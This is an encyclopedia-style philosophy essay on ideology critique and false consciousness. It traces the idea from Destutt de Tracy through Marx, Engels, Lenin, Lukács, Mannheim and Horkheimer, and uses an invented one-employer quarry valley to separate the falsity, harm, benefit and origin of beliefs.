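# Ideology critique and false consciousness: can a value be discredited because it serves the powerful?

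## What it means to call a belief or value ideological

Ideology critique is a kind of social criticism. Its practitioners argue that some beliefs and values help keep a dominant group dominant, and that recognizing this gives people a reason to doubt them. Much of the vocabulary comes from Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and later Marxists. Feminist and anti-racist philosophers have since adopted it for their own purposes.

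The subject begins with the question of why people who lose from a social order often seem to accept it, although they usually outnumber those who gain. In 1832 the English radical William Benbow asked whether any power could have reduced the people to their present state if they had understood their true interests. The political theorist William Clare Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the theory of ideology to that way of thinking. The philosopher Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, wants to explain why people do not always reject being oppressed, exploited or even enslaved.

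The classic explanation of why oppressed people accept their situation is that they see it wrongly, and that the error keeps them in it. One person may easily misjudge his own interests, but it is harder to believe that a whole class of people makes the same mistake, always in the same direction, for generations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this supposition the "Not-Very-Bright Thesis".

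### A valley with one employer

In an invented valley, one man owns the slate quarry, which provides the only work. He also owns the school and the newspaper, so he picks the schoolmaster and the editor. After two generations of this, the people believe that his rule is fair and that obedience is a virtue. They are sincere, and say the same things at home, where no foreman can hear them.

The author of an invented example can simply state what the quarrymen believe. A visitor to a real valley would see that nobody strikes, and might conclude that the quarrymen think well of the owner when they are only afraid of losing their houses. Theorists of ideology have often reasoned this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that false consciousness is supposed to explain the lack of revolt, so the lack of revolt cannot also be the evidence for false consciousness.

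Someone who calls the quarrymen's opinion of their employer "ideological" may mean any of four things:

- The belief is false.
- It harms the people who hold it.
- It benefits the employer.
- People hold it because it benefits the employer.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, even though all four may well be true in the valley. For other beliefs the quarrymen hold, some of the claims are true while others are false.

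The villagers believe that the lake above the quarry has no bottom. This is false, but it comes from an old story, hurts nobody, and earns the quarry owner nothing. They believe that the slate will run out in twenty years, because a surveyor correctly told them so. Knowing this has left half the village gloomy and drinking, and they split slate badly as a result, so the owner loses by it too. They also believe that the mountain pass is deadly in January. They are right, and the belief saves their lives. It also helps the owner, since nobody leaves for the next valley in his busiest month, but they believe it because they have seen the snow.

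Falsity, harm and benefit can therefore each occur without the others. A belief can also be true and useful to everyone even when people hold it because it benefits the powerful. Suppose the school teaches sound geology only because the owner wants men who can read a rock face, and he would close the class if it did not pay. The quarrymen then hold true geological beliefs because those beliefs benefit their employer. In *How Are Ideologies False?* (2025), the philosopher Brian Leiter makes the same point about natural science as a whole. Capitalists have a strong economic interest in understanding nature correctly and probably encourage science for that reason, but this does not make the science any less true.

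The geology lesson still benefits the owner, but people can hold a belief because of the owner's interests even if it does not benefit him now. The benefit may lie in the past. Perhaps the owner's grandfather had the school teach that valley slate is the best in the country, because proud men did not leave for other quarries. The slate really is the best and the pride does no harm, but now that the other quarries have closed, it no longer helps the owner either. The lesson has just stayed in the book. The benefit may also never have existed, because the owner miscalculated. He has the school teach obedience because he expects to gain by it, but the men become too meek to tell him that the rock face is about to come down.

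Critics most readily confuse a belief's harm to the people who hold it with its benefit to their employer, as if a quarry owner could gain only what his workers lose. Brian Kogelmann, who asks why oppressive systems last, explores the possibility that a ruling class's ideas prevail because believing them is good for the oppressed. A quarryman who believes he should obey the owner, for example, keeps his house and sleeps at night. Whether he would be better off if nobody in the valley had been taught to obey is a separate question, which depends on what the real alternatives are.

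The quarry owner is mistaken too. Everyone who dines with him depends on him, so he hears at every dinner that the men adore him, and he may one day lose the quarry because he believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is better evidence for this kind of self-harming error among rulers than among the ruled.

### What the word covers

Scholars usually credit the word "ideology" to Antoine Destutt de Tracy, a French philosopher of the revolutionary period, who used it to name a science of ideas that he hoped would cure people of false and blind habits of mind. The word later came to be used as an accusation too. It now has so many uses that they may share no single concept, but one division among them matters more than the others.

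In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a group's shared stock of ideas and values, and the word implies no criticism. In *Theories of Ideology*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Elizabeth Levinson (2025) think of such an ideology as a simplified map of the social world that shows people where to go and with whom. They insist that such maps can guide rebels as well as loyal subjects, citing the role historians give to revolutionary ideas in France and Russia. If the quarrymen in the next valley have a union and a shared belief in solidarity, they have an ideology in this sense, just as the people of the obedient valley do.

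In the critical sense, a belief, value or practice is ideological if it helps to sustain domination and is also defective, and the critic has to say what the defect is. It might work against the interests of the people who hold it, or draw them into injustice, as when an obedient quarryman helps to evict his neighbour. It might also be mistaken, or held on bad grounds. A critic who finds only that people in the valley share an old-fashioned outlook has identified an ideology in the descriptive sense but has not yet criticised it.

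The things people call ideological also differ in kind. "The quarry cannot pay more than it does" is a belief about how the world is. "Obedience is a virtue" is a value, a view about how people ought to be. "His rule is fair" combines the two, because it rests partly on what the quarry can afford and partly on a standard of fairness. Someone with the account books can check the part about money.

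The standard itself may not be the kind of thing that can be false. As Leiter points out, a desire or an emotion can be painful or frustrated, but it cannot be false, and philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements are more like beliefs or more like attitudes. If there are moral truths, the quarrymen may be wrong about obedience, but the critic needs a moral argument to show it, and the story about the school and the newspaper does not provide one. A critic who prefers to stay out of that dispute can look for a false belief that supports the value, for instance that obedience serves the owner and the quarrymen equally well. Or she can say, with Rosen, that values are defective when they go against the interests of the people who have them. Either way, she is now claiming a factual mistake or a harm rather than that the value itself is untrue, and she needs evidence for that claim.

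*False consciousness* is the usual name for a distorted view of one's situation, one's interests, or the real causes of one's own beliefs. A quarryman who thinks the market sets his wage, when the owner sets it, has a distorted view of his situation. If he also thinks he worked out the worth of obedience for himself, when he learned it from a schoolbook, he is wrong about the cause of his belief. McCoy adds that the term covers desires as well as beliefs, since the person both misjudges his interests and wants to act in a way that frustrates them.

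That brings in *real interests*, meaning what people would want for themselves if they were informed and free. The quarryman says he wants only steady work. If he had seen the accident records, and could speak without risking his house, he might want a say in where the men dig. Buchanan and Levinson set out a range of versions. In the weakest, his real interests are the ones he would recognise under good conditions for thinking. In the strongest, a theory of justice or of human good determines them, whether or not he would recognise them.

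The stronger the version, the closer the critic comes to telling the quarrymen what is good for them. But if she counts only the wants that people already have, a school that teaches the quarrymen to want only what the owner provides leaves her with no complaint to make on their behalf, precisely because it succeeded.

### Holding a value because it serves someone

*Legitimation* is the process by which people come to regard a form of rule as rightful. In the valley, it includes the annual Founder's Day, the editorials, and the schoolmaster's lesson on gratitude. Social psychologists use the word neutrally. In their sense, to legitimise an order is to cause people to believe that it is rightful, so an unjust order can be legitimised too.

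The lessons and editorials may explain why the quarrymen value obedience, but they need explaining too. One possible explanation is that they exist because they keep the owner secure. This is a *functional explanation*, which accounts for a thing by its useful effects. Buchanan and Levinson give the example of saying that it rained because the trees needed water. This explains the rain by what it did for the trees, whereas an ordinary causal explanation would mention water and the state of the atmosphere.

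The rain example also shows that a thing can have a useful effect without existing because of it. The trees needed water and the rain helped them, but their need did not bring the clouds. A claim about function is therefore stronger than a claim about effects, and to support it the critic has to find a mechanism by which the useful effect helps produce or sustain the thing that has it. The mechanism may be deliberate, as when the owner reads the schoolbooks and dismisses any schoolmaster whose pupils argue. It may also be unplanned. Families that quarrel with the owner lose their houses and leave, families that bring up obedient children stay, and after forty years the valley is full of obedient families.

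These are claims about the history of the valley, and a critic could check them against records of dismissals and evictions and old editions of the schoolbook. If she finds no such evidence, the value may still suit the owner very well, but only by luck. Showing how much money obedience makes for him does not help her here, because it shows that he benefits from the value, not what caused people to hold it.

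### What a suspect origin can show

Suppose a quarryman finds a letter in which the owner tells the newspaper's editor to print, every winter before the wage talks, that the quarry cannot pay more than it does, and to print it whatever the accounts show. The quarryman has believed since boyhood that the quarry cannot pay more, and the newspaper has been his only source for that belief.

He may immediately conclude that the quarry can pay more. That would be the *genetic fallacy*, inferring that a claim is false from how it arose. If the owner would print the sentence whether or not it was true, the letter is not evidence either way about the quarry's finances. Philosophers have long drawn the underlying distinction between the context of discovery, or how someone came by an idea, and the context of justification, or what supports it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, dates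 the wide agreement on its importance to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach.

The quarryman could more easily defend a weaker conclusion, that he has no good reason to believe the quarry cannot pay more. His only reason was that the newspaper printed it, and he now knows the newspaper would have printed it whether or not it was true. He also has no good reason yet to believe that the quarry can pay more. This is *genealogical debunking*, an argument that a belief or value loses its justification because of how people came to hold it. Such an argument does not show that the belief is false.

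Somebody has to check the ledgers to show that the claim is false. If they record large profits, the claim is false and the letter hardly matters. If they record a thin margin, the claim is true, and the clerk who keeps the ledgers has an excellent reason to believe it, even though he first read it in the same newspaper. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the point with arithmetic. A person may have been drunk when he learned that there is no largest prime number, or may have bet on it, but neither fact matters if he has the proof.

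A person can therefore hold a true belief for a bad reason, or a false belief for a good one. Rosen imagines a people with no real astronomy who believe that the earth circles the sun because the sun stands for the king, the earth stands for his subjects, and subjects move around a king. Their belief is true, but their reason for it is political and has nothing to do with planets, and Rosen thinks the belief could still count as ideological. In the valley, a clerk who trusts a ledger containing an honest mistake has a good reason for a false belief, and no one would call him a victim of ideology for that.

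The case is harder when the clerk has seen the ledgers and they support his belief, but out of loyalty he would have believed the owner anyway. Jon Elster's *Belief, Bias, and Ideology* (1982) describes people like this, who have good reasons to be satisfied with themselves but seem like they would be just as satisfied without those reasons. The clerk has a reason for his belief but does not hold it because of that reason. An argument from origins may show that we shouldn't rely on his judgement next year, when the figures could be different, but this year's figures still support his belief.

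The beliefs discussed so far could be checked against a ledger. Rosen argues that the motives behind an idea never suffice to disprove it, but that they become relevant when neither logic nor evidence settles the matter independently, and that a person whose only ground for a belief is that it cheers him up should distrust it. Logic and evidence often can't settle whether a value is right. The quarryman can't look up whether obedience is a virtue in an account book, so learning how that lesson got into his schoolbook gives him more cause for suspicion than he had about wages.

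He can still ask what reasons there are for obedience apart from the schoolbook, and he may find one. When a crew is blasting under a loose face, one person has to give the orders and the others have to follow them at once. That reason holds no matter who paid the schoolmaster, but it covers only the blasting. He would need another reason to go on thinking that he owes the owner obedience over the rent.

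## Marx and Engels on ruling ideas and false consciousness

Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in 1796 for the science of ideas he presented to the Institut de France, a learned academy in Paris. He held that each perception is accurate on its own, and that error comes from desire, because people see what they want to see and overlook what does not suit them. Some of their feelings, he wrote, create in them a "false and blind consciousness". His cure was to analyse one's feelings and keep only those that rest on sound judgement, and he wanted schools to teach everyone how to do it. He expected the rich to resist, because they would have to learn that the idle among them were good for nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ideology in this original sense was a remedy for false consciousness, although people later conflated the two terms.

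After 1801 Napoleon Bonaparte wanted Catholic support, so he attacked Destutt's circle, the *idéologues*, as rationalists and materialists who would replace Christian tradition with a system of their own invention. The name became an insult for people lost in abstractions. Many historians think that Karl Marx inherited the insult and so reversed Destutt's meaning of "ideology". Roberts calls this story almost entirely fiction. He grants that Marx used the insult in some early writings, but Marx also copied out several pages of Destutt in Paris in 1844. Roberts thinks Marx kept Destutt's meaning, the attempt to free people from illusions by argument, but found the attempt ridiculous.

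The copied pages show that Marx knew the original meaning of "ideology", which was one kind of teaching project, but not that he kept to it. A year or two later he was counting morality, religion and metaphysics as ideology, which is hard to reconcile with that meaning.

### The manuscripts of 1845 and 1846

Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote *The German Ideology* as a critique of the German "ideologists", but they could not get it printed. In 1859 Marx recalled that they had left it to the "gnawing criticism of the mice", content to have cleared up their own minds. According to Roberts, who draws on Johnson's 2022 research, the papers lay in a party archive until David Ryazanov found them in 1923. Ryazanov published parts in 1926, and the whole came out in 1932. Lenin never saw it. The book is partly the work of its editors, who had to handle gaps, crossed-out passages and notes in the margin.

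*The German Ideology* criticizes the Young Hegelians, a group of German philosophers, including Bruno Bauer and Max Stirner, who had turned Hegel's philosophy against religion. It accuses them of believing that people's ideas are their real chains, so that people need only exchange their present consciousness for a better one. It calls them the "staunchest conservatives", despite their talk of shattering the world, because they fight phrases with other phrases and leave everything else as it was.

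Marx proposes to explain people's ideas by how they make their living. Ideologists do the opposite, and he compares their view to the upside-down image in a camera obscura, a dark chamber that light enters through a small hole. He gives the example of a historian who sees that religion and the state uphold a society's castes, and concludes that the caste system produced its crude division of labour. Marx thinks the division of labour came first.

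He also explains why educated people make this mistake so regularly. Once a society can spare some of its members from manual work, it has jurists, politicians and philosophers who handle ideas all day, and to them ideas seem to lead society. The quarry owner's lawyer, who spends his life drafting leases, may suppose that families in the valley must obey the owner because the leases require it. The leases do matter, but the owner could dictate their terms because he already had the only houses.

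This is a plausible account of an occupational habit, though Marx supports it with mockery rather than evidence. It does not yet help explain why poor people put up with their rulers. Roberts stresses that Marx thought the Young Hegelians' ideas were useless to everyone, including the German ruling class.

### The ruling ideas

In the best-known passage of *The German Ideology*, Marx writes that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". He argues that this is because the class that owns the means of material production also controls "the means of mental production", so the ideas of people who lack those means are generally subject to it. He says the leading ideas were honour and loyalty while aristocrats ruled, and freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie. Where king, nobles and bourgeoisie still shared power, the leading doctrine was the separation of powers,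 which its defenders presented as an eternal law.

Marx finds the division of labour inside the ruling class too. Some of its members earn their living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself, while the others are busy running things and accept these ideas more passively. The two groups may come to dislike each other, but Marx expects the quarrel to end as soon as anything threatens the class as a whole.

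A class that wants to replace the old rulers has to present its own interest as everybody's. Marx noted in the margin that this illusion of common interests is true in the beginning, because a rising class shares an enemy with everyone else below the old rulers. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, it enabled many proletarians to rise, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves. The claim becomes false later, as the new rulers' interest diverges from everyone else's. A claim such as "our interests are the same" can therefore be true in one decade and false in another, even if the same people keep making it for the same reasons. A critic who knows only who makes the claim and who profits from it can't tell whether it is true.

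Interpreters disagree about what Marx meant when he wrote that other people's ideas are "subject to" the ruling class. Many take him to hold the dominant ideology thesis, which says that subordinate groups adopt the ruling group's ideas and that this keeps them subordinate. Roberts thinks Marx was making a more ordinary point about presses, libraries and universities. On his reading, the rulers decide what gets printed, and everyone else faces censorship, poor schooling and exhausting work. Roberts's version would be true in the valley if the owner had the only newspaper and nobody could print a reply. The dominant ideology thesis would also require the quarrymen to believe what they read.

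The text gives Roberts some support. Marx allows that revolutionary ideas can exist, provided that a revolutionary class already exists, and he writes that the German philosophers' notions do not exist for the proletariat. He adds that if workers ever had such notions, religion for instance, circumstances have long since dissolved them. Marx gives no evidence for this bold claim about workers' religion. Social scientists have since tested what subordinate groups believe, and neither reading can be assumed to fit the results.

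Marx assumes in this passage that whoever controls material production also controls mental production, and that whoever controls mental production controls what other people think. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, finds no argument for either step. The means of mental production are unclear, since everyone has a brain, though they might include education, free time and protection from censorship. Baumann also points out that an absolute ruler has power over his court musicians without ruling them musically.

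### The 1859 preface and commodity fetishism

For decades Marxists had to rely mainly on what Marx had published, above all a page in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). Marx argues there that relations of production, roughly who owns what and who works for whom, make up the economic structure of society. A legal and political superstructure rises on this foundation, and certain forms of consciousness correspond to it. When property relations start to hold back a society's productive powers, an era of social revolution begins. People "become conscious of this conflict and fight it out" in legal, political, religious, artistic or philosophic forms, which Marx calls ideological.

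The rebels' ideas would count as ideological here along with the rulers'. Marx also claims more generally that people's social existence determines their consciousness, and readers have often taken this as his definition of ideology. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, argues that it cannot be, because if social existence shapes all consciousness, it shapes the unideological kind too. For the same reason, being shaped by social existence cannot discredit an idea. Marx clearly did not think it discredited his own views, since he ends the preface by calling them the result of conscientious research.

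McCarney argues that, for Marx, ideas are ideological because of the class interests they serve in a struggle, wherever they came from. His best evidence is what Marx wrote about two English economists. Marx accused Thomas Malthus of falsifying his conclusions to please the aristocracy. He admired David Ricardo as an honest inquirer who would not adapt his science to anyone's wishes. Yet he thought Ricardo's theory on the whole served the industrial bourgeoisie and contained the central doctrine of bourgeois economics, that the laws of capitalism are laws of nature.

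Ricardo could be honest and still be wrong, but Marx did not think its usefulness to manufacturers made the doctrine false. McCarney notes that Marx combined his explanations of where economic ideas came from with detailed scientific and logical criticism of their content. In practice, Marx therefore held critics to a much higher standard than the one in the popular version of his theory.

Another dispute concerns what Marx, in the first volume of *Capital*, called the fetishism of commodities. People in a market society see goods as independent things with power over them, although the goods and their prices result from relations between people. When the price of slate drops and their wages fall too, quarrymen say that slate has fallen, as they might say that a river has fallen. But the price dropped because builders are buying less or other quarries are producing more.

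According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terry Eagleton and Norman Geras are among those who treat fetishism as a development of Marx's theory of ideology, on the grounds that a market society regularly mystifies its members. Étienne Balibar, Charles Mills and Roberts reply that Marx never calls fetishism ideology. The few times the word "ideology" appears in *Capital*, it refers to political economists and others who work with ideas.

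That reply settles the question of Marx's terminology, but not whether a theory of ideology should include fetishism. For that question, how the belief arises matters more than what Marx called it. Nobody has to teach the quarrymen that prices, like the weather, are outside anyone's control. They learn it by selling their labour, and the owner learns it from the same prices. A critic can still say that they are mistaken, but she cannot discredit the belief by finding out who spread it. The belief may help the owner, because people do not blame anyone for the weather, but that is a guess about the quarrymen's politics. Baumann objects that fetishism by itself does not explain how such beliefs keep a social order stable.

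### What Engels thought was false

The phrase "false consciousness" owes its place in Marxism to a letter that Engels wrote to the historian Franz Mehring on 14 July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, he admits that he and Marx had been so concerned to derive legal, political and other notions from economic facts that they neglected to explain how people come to form those notions.

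In Engels's brief sketch of an explanation, an ideologist thinks consciously, but "with a false consciousness", because he does not know what really impels him. If he knew, the process would not be ideological. Because he works with thoughts all day, he imagines that other thoughts move him. The ideologist reads the history of philosophy as a series of victories by better arguments, in which Hegel overcomes Kant and Rousseau overcomes Montesquieu, and he explains Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who wanted the state to manage trade, in the same way. Engels jokes that on this view Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade, and spared everyone five hundred years of misery.

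Engels is describing a thinker who is mistaken about the causes of his own thinking. Smith could be right about trade and still be wrong about why he and his readers came to think so when they did. In *Knowledge and Ideology*, Morris borrows two terms for this distinction from the philosopher Tommie Shelby. An *illusion* is a defect in the content of a belief, while *false consciousness* concerns how someone holds it.

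English versions of Engels's letter translate an important phrase differently. In one, the thinker does not know his "real motives". In *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1893*, he is unaware of his "real driving forces". A motive sounds like a private wish that he could discover by being honest with himself, whereas driving forces may be changes in trade and industry that honesty alone would not reveal. The second translation suits the context better, since Engels goes on to blame the thinker for not looking for a "more remote process independent of thought".

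Engels connects ideologists' mistake about the causes of their ideas with one kind of mistake in the ideas themselves. The ideologists he has in mind also believe that capitalist production is eternal. Someone who thinks he reached his theory of trade by pure thought has no reason to expect that it holds only for societies like his own, so he is likely to claim too much for it. Defenders of the separation of powers did the same when they treated a compromise between three classes as an eternal law. This gives a reader good reason to check how far a theory applies, though it might turn out to hold more widely than Engels thought.

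Engels also rejects the idea that thought has no influence because it has economic causes. Once an idea exists, he writes, it can affect its surroundings and even its own causes. The claim that beliefs help keep rulers in power requires at least that beliefs can have such effects.

Engels's definition excludes liars. The editor who prints on the owner's orders that the quarry cannot pay more knows why he prints it, so he is not an ideologist in Engels's sense. The quarryman who takes the schoolbook's lesson on obedience for his own idea may well be one. Under this definition Malthus would not be an ideologist either, because by Marx's account he knowingly falsified his conclusions. On McCarney's reading, however, Malthus is a clear example. The letter and the economic writings seem to use different definitions.

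### Three accounts or one

Baumann concludes that Marx never had a developed theory of ideology, only pieces of three accounts. In the superstructure account, people's social circumstances produce their ideas about society. In the ruling-ideas account, the class that controls production also controls what people think. Baumann calls the third account "false consciousness," but unlike Engels, he uses the term for the illusion that a class's particular interest is the common interest. He argues that a class can efficiently convince others of this only if it believes it itself.

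Each account leaves out something that the others might supply. Baumann notes that the superstructure account, as Marx states it in 1859, is equally consistent with circumstances that give people true beliefs, false beliefs, no beliefs or confusion. The ruling-ideas account might explain why certain ideas prevail, but it gives no reason to think them false. The illusion of a common interest is false, at least once the rulers' interest has diverged from everyone else's, but Marx does not explain how it arises or why people outside the ruling class would share it.

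The superstructure and ruling-ideas accounts are in tension. If people's position shapes their outlook, the quarrymen should have one outlook and the owner another, with no ruling ideas in common. Rosen makes a related complaint, that Marx explains the ideas of the rulers and of the ruled in different ways. A defender could answer that the quarrymen's position includes the owner's school and newspaper as well as the rock face. That removes the conflict, but "position" then covers everything that could influence a person, so the theory no longer rules much out.

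Baumann thinks the ruling-ideas and false-consciousness accounts have a better chance of combining. The owner persuades himself, as people with a stake in a question often do, that what is good for the quarry is good for everyone. He prints this opinion in the newspaper because he believes it. This would explain, without any conspiracy, why the newspaper flatters him and why everyone reads it. But it would not show that the quarrymen are convinced, or that he gains if they are. Baumann cites Elster's point that a belief that arises from someone's interest need not serve that interest.

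He also complains that Marx deals almost entirely with beliefs and says little about how a desire or a value could be wrong. Marx's own examples include the values of honour, loyalty, freedom and equality. Marx explains why each came to prominence but gives no test for whether a person should go on valuing loyalty after the aristocrats have gone.

Others have tried to defend Marx against the charge of confusion. Morris sets out three ways to read him. The first is Eagleton's, who thinks that Marx wavers between ideology as illusion and ideology as a class's intellectual weapons. On the second, Marx may have meant that a belief is ideological only if its content, function and origin are all defective. That would give the critic a demanding but clear test, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of Ricardo, whose motives Marx thought blameless. Morris himself believes the third, that Marx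 had a single theory of knowledge in which sound inquiry legitimately depends on the inquirer's social aims and position. A defender of that reading has to explain which positions help a person see clearly, and how anyone else could check.

### From hidden causes to mistaken interests

In later Marxist usage, the typical victim of false consciousness is a worker who misjudges his own interests. Roberts does not find this idea in Marx or Engels, and traces it to a practical problem Lenin faced in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). Lenin was sure that Russian workers would gain from socialism, but to fight for it they had to risk their jobs, homes and lives for something that might take decades. Their need to make a living therefore conflicted with their reasons to fight for their freedom. He wanted a national newspaper to connect grievances in one factory with the whole political order, because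 people who worked fifty or sixty hours a week had little time to make the connection themselves.

Lenin used "ideology" for both bourgeois and socialist creeds, and he recognised no others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this led Marxists, in a bitterly divided politics, to equate the correct party line with class consciousness and any departure from it with false consciousness.

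Showing that people mistake their own interests takes different evidence from showing that they misunderstand why their ideas won. Engels could point to the history of trade to show that Smith's admirers misunderstood why his ideas won. Lenin complained of the trade unionist view that an extra kopeck on the rouble was worth more than any socialism. To show that a worker who held this view was mistaken, a critic must know what is really good for him and how likely the revolution is to succeed. The worker may have weighed the same risks as Lenin and decided that they were too high for a man with children.

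## Lukács, Mannheim and the Frankfurt School, 1923 to 1973

In *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin recognised only bourgeois and socialist ideology because he thought nobody in a society divided into classes could think from above those classes. He argued that workers whom socialists leave alone will drift towards bourgeois ideology, because it is older and more fully developed and its supporters have far more means of spreading it. He thought strikes could teach workers to form unions and demand labour laws, but that socialism came from educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, so socialists had to bring it to the workers from outside.

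Lenin did not think this origin counted against socialism. He believed that socialism explained the workers' misery more correctly than any other theory, and he quoted Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German social democracy, who held that it rested on modern science. On this account, socialism is true and serves the workers, but their position gives them no special insight into it. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, by contrast, tried to show that capitalist society can be seen as a whole only from the workers' position.

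### What a class would think

Lukács joined the Hungarian Communist Party in 1918 and ran education for the council republic of 1919. After it fell, having lasted 133 days, he fled to Austria, where he published *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), a collection of essays from those years.

Lukács's essay *Class Consciousness* (1920) takes up Engels's remark that people make history with a false consciousness. Lukács thinks a critic who calls this consciousness false must also show why it makes sense to people in their situation. He borrows an example from Marx, who held that a worker produces more in a day than his wage is worth. Because the wage is for the day, it seems to pay for every hour of work. Under slavery the illusion is reversed, because all of a slave's labour looks unpaid even though he spends part of the day producing his own keep. Both illusions can arise without anyone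 lying. The example depends on Marx's theory of wages, however, which most economists now reject.

Lukács's central idea is *imputed* class consciousness. A society contains only a limited number of typical positions in production, such as wage worker, capitalist or small peasant. For each position, the critic asks what people in it would think and feel if they could grasp both their situation and its connection with society as a whole. The answer is the consciousness of that class, even if none of its members has ever thought that way. Lukács says explicitly that it is neither the sum nor the average of what they actually think, so a survey of the class would not reveal it.

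A doctor reasons in this way when he says what a patient would want if the patient had seen the X-ray. But doctors largely agree on how to read X-rays, while people who study society disagree about what society as a whole looks like. A Marxist may say that a fully informed quarryman would want to abolish wage labour, and a liberal economist that he would want a second employer in the valley. Both are imputing a consciousness to him, and the definition doesn't show which of them is right.

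Lukács next asks how much of society a class can understand from its position. Small peasants live apart from one another and borrow their slogans from other classes, so they have supported both revolutionary and reactionary movements. In feudal society, privileges and legal ranks hid the economy from everyone. The bourgeoisie can understand more, since capitalism ties the whole economy together, but it thinks from the standpoint of the individual capitalist, who experiences the results of everybody's dealings as a law of nature. Lukács claims that it therefore cannot understand economic crises. A sound theory of crises exists, he says, but accepting it would require seeing society from another class's standpoint, and no class does that unless it is ready to give up power.

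This argument has to apply to classes rather than individuals, because Engels was part-owner of a cotton business and still accepted the theory. But if Engels could see what his class could not, then a social position makes some truths unwelcome but not impossible to see, which is a weaker and more believable claim.

### Reification and the privilege of the workers

Lukács extends Marx's account of commodity fetishism from prices to the rest of life and calls the result *reification*. He argues that under capitalism, law, administration and even personal qualities come to look like separate, measurable objects that follow their own rules, and people lose sight of the human relations that produce them. He considers journalism the most grotesque case, because journalists sell their temperament and convictions. An editor who prints whatever the owner wants would be an example.

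Lukács thinks that workers can break through reification because they sell themselves by the hour. A worker who learns how commodities work learns about himself, whereas a capitalist learns about things he owns. Lukács believes that this knowledge changes the worker, who can no longer see himself as a mere thing. Workers also make the commodities on which all capitalist relations depend. As a class they are therefore both the makers of this society and what it is made of, and in Hegel's language Lukács calls them the "identical subject-object" of history. He also holds that their long-term interest coincides with humanity's, because they can free themselves only by abolishing classes, and that they alone would therefore have no reason to hide anything.

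Roberts finds this far too convenient. Lukács treats the factory as both a small model of capitalist society and the source of all its relations, and Roberts thinks he establishes neither claim. It is also unclear why making something should give people knowledge of it. A man can split slate for forty years without learning how the bank that finances the quarry sets its rates. The claim about interests is stronger, since people do investigate more honestly when they have nothing to lose by the answer. But it shows only that workers have a motive to look at society as a whole, not that they understand it.

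Lukács knew that most workers wanted higher wages and safer jobs more than revolution. He put this down to the distance between their actual thoughts and their imputed consciousness, which it was the Communist Party's task to close. No opinion a worker expresses can then count against the theory, because under the theory, disagreement is itself evidence of that distance. Lukács reasons the same way about the defeat of the German peasants in 1525. The Marxist historian Ervin Szabó had said that the princes simply crushed them by force. Lukács replies that the deepest reason was class consciousness, says that anyone who looks at the military history will see this, and gives no further evidence.

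The Weekly Worker's *Scenes from history* quotes Lukács's 1967 statement that by imputed consciousness he had meant the same thing as Lenin in *What Is To Be Done?* He also conceded that he had made Lenin's practical idea purely intellectual, and that only a miracle could have turned it into revolutionary action.

### Mannheim turns the theory on the critic

Karl Mannheim had belonged to Lukács's circle in Budapest before he became a sociologist in Germany. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) he agreed with Lukács that social position shapes thought, but saw no reason to exempt any class. He argued that the quarryman's outlook reflects his position just as the owner's does, and that the same is true of the Marxist who explains them both.

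Mannheim reached this conclusion by widening the idea of ideology in stages. People have always suspected opponents of shading the truth on particular points because it suits them. Marxists went further and traced an opponent's entire way of thinking, down to his concepts, to his place in society. Mannheim's last step, which he thought consistency required, was to apply this analysis to everyone. The theory of ideology then becomes what he called the *sociology of knowledge*, the study of how all social thought depends on the situation of the people who think it.

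Mannheim's claim that all social thought reflects a social position applies to itself. If reflecting a position were enough to discredit an idea, his theory would discredit itself. If it is not enough, he has to explain what discovering an idea's position does show, and how anyone can still call one outlook better than another.

Mannheim argued that tracing a view to a social position does not refute it, but does affect how far people should trust it, because they have reason to suspect that it holds only within limits. He compared thinkers to people looking at an object from different sides. Each sees something real and goes wrong only by taking his side for the whole. Mannheim preferred to call this "relationism" rather than relativism, because he did not believe that all views are equally good.

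Mannheim thought some views are plainly worse because they no longer fit the times. His example was a landowner who already runs his estate as a capitalist business but still describes himself as a father to his labourers. A quarry owner who talks this way but evicts his workers when the price of slate falls is making the same mistake, and one can see this without a complete theory of society. But the test works only for outdated ideas, and an idea can fit its time and still be unjust.

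Mannheim also needed somebody to combine the partial views. He assigned the task to intellectuals, whom he called the "socially unattached intelligentsia", a phrase from the sociologist Alfred Weber. Intellectuals come from many classes, and their common education exposes them to all the conflicting outlooks at once. Mannheim considered them only *relatively* unattached, but he hoped they could learn to notice their own ties, as a village boy who moves to the city discovers that his old way of thinking was rural.

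Intellectuals also need an income, however. A quarryman's son who goes to university and comes back as the schoolmaster may understand both the quarrymen and the owner better than they understand each other, but the owner can dismiss him if he says which of them is right. Mannheim's proposal is best read as advice on becoming less partial. It gives other people no way to check whether an intellectual has succeeded.

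### Horkheimer and Adorno reply

Max Horkheimer published "A New Concept of Ideology?" in 1930, shortly before he took over the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The thinkers around the institute later became known as the Frankfurt School, and they called their approach *critical theory*.

Horkheimer asked why a judgement should be less true because it depends on a social situation, since insight depends on one as much as error does. He argued that Mannheim could treat situated thought as merely partial only because he was implicitly comparing it with an eternal and complete truth. Without that standard, a belief's social origin is no objection to it, and if every view is ideological, calling one ideological does not distinguish it from the others. The critic has to show what is wrong with the particular belief, and Marx had done so because he wanted to change the society that produced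 it.

Mannheim could reply that he had asked only about the scope of a view, and that people who learn that all their sources share a social position have good reason to consult others. That advice is sensible, but it is no longer a criticism of ideology.

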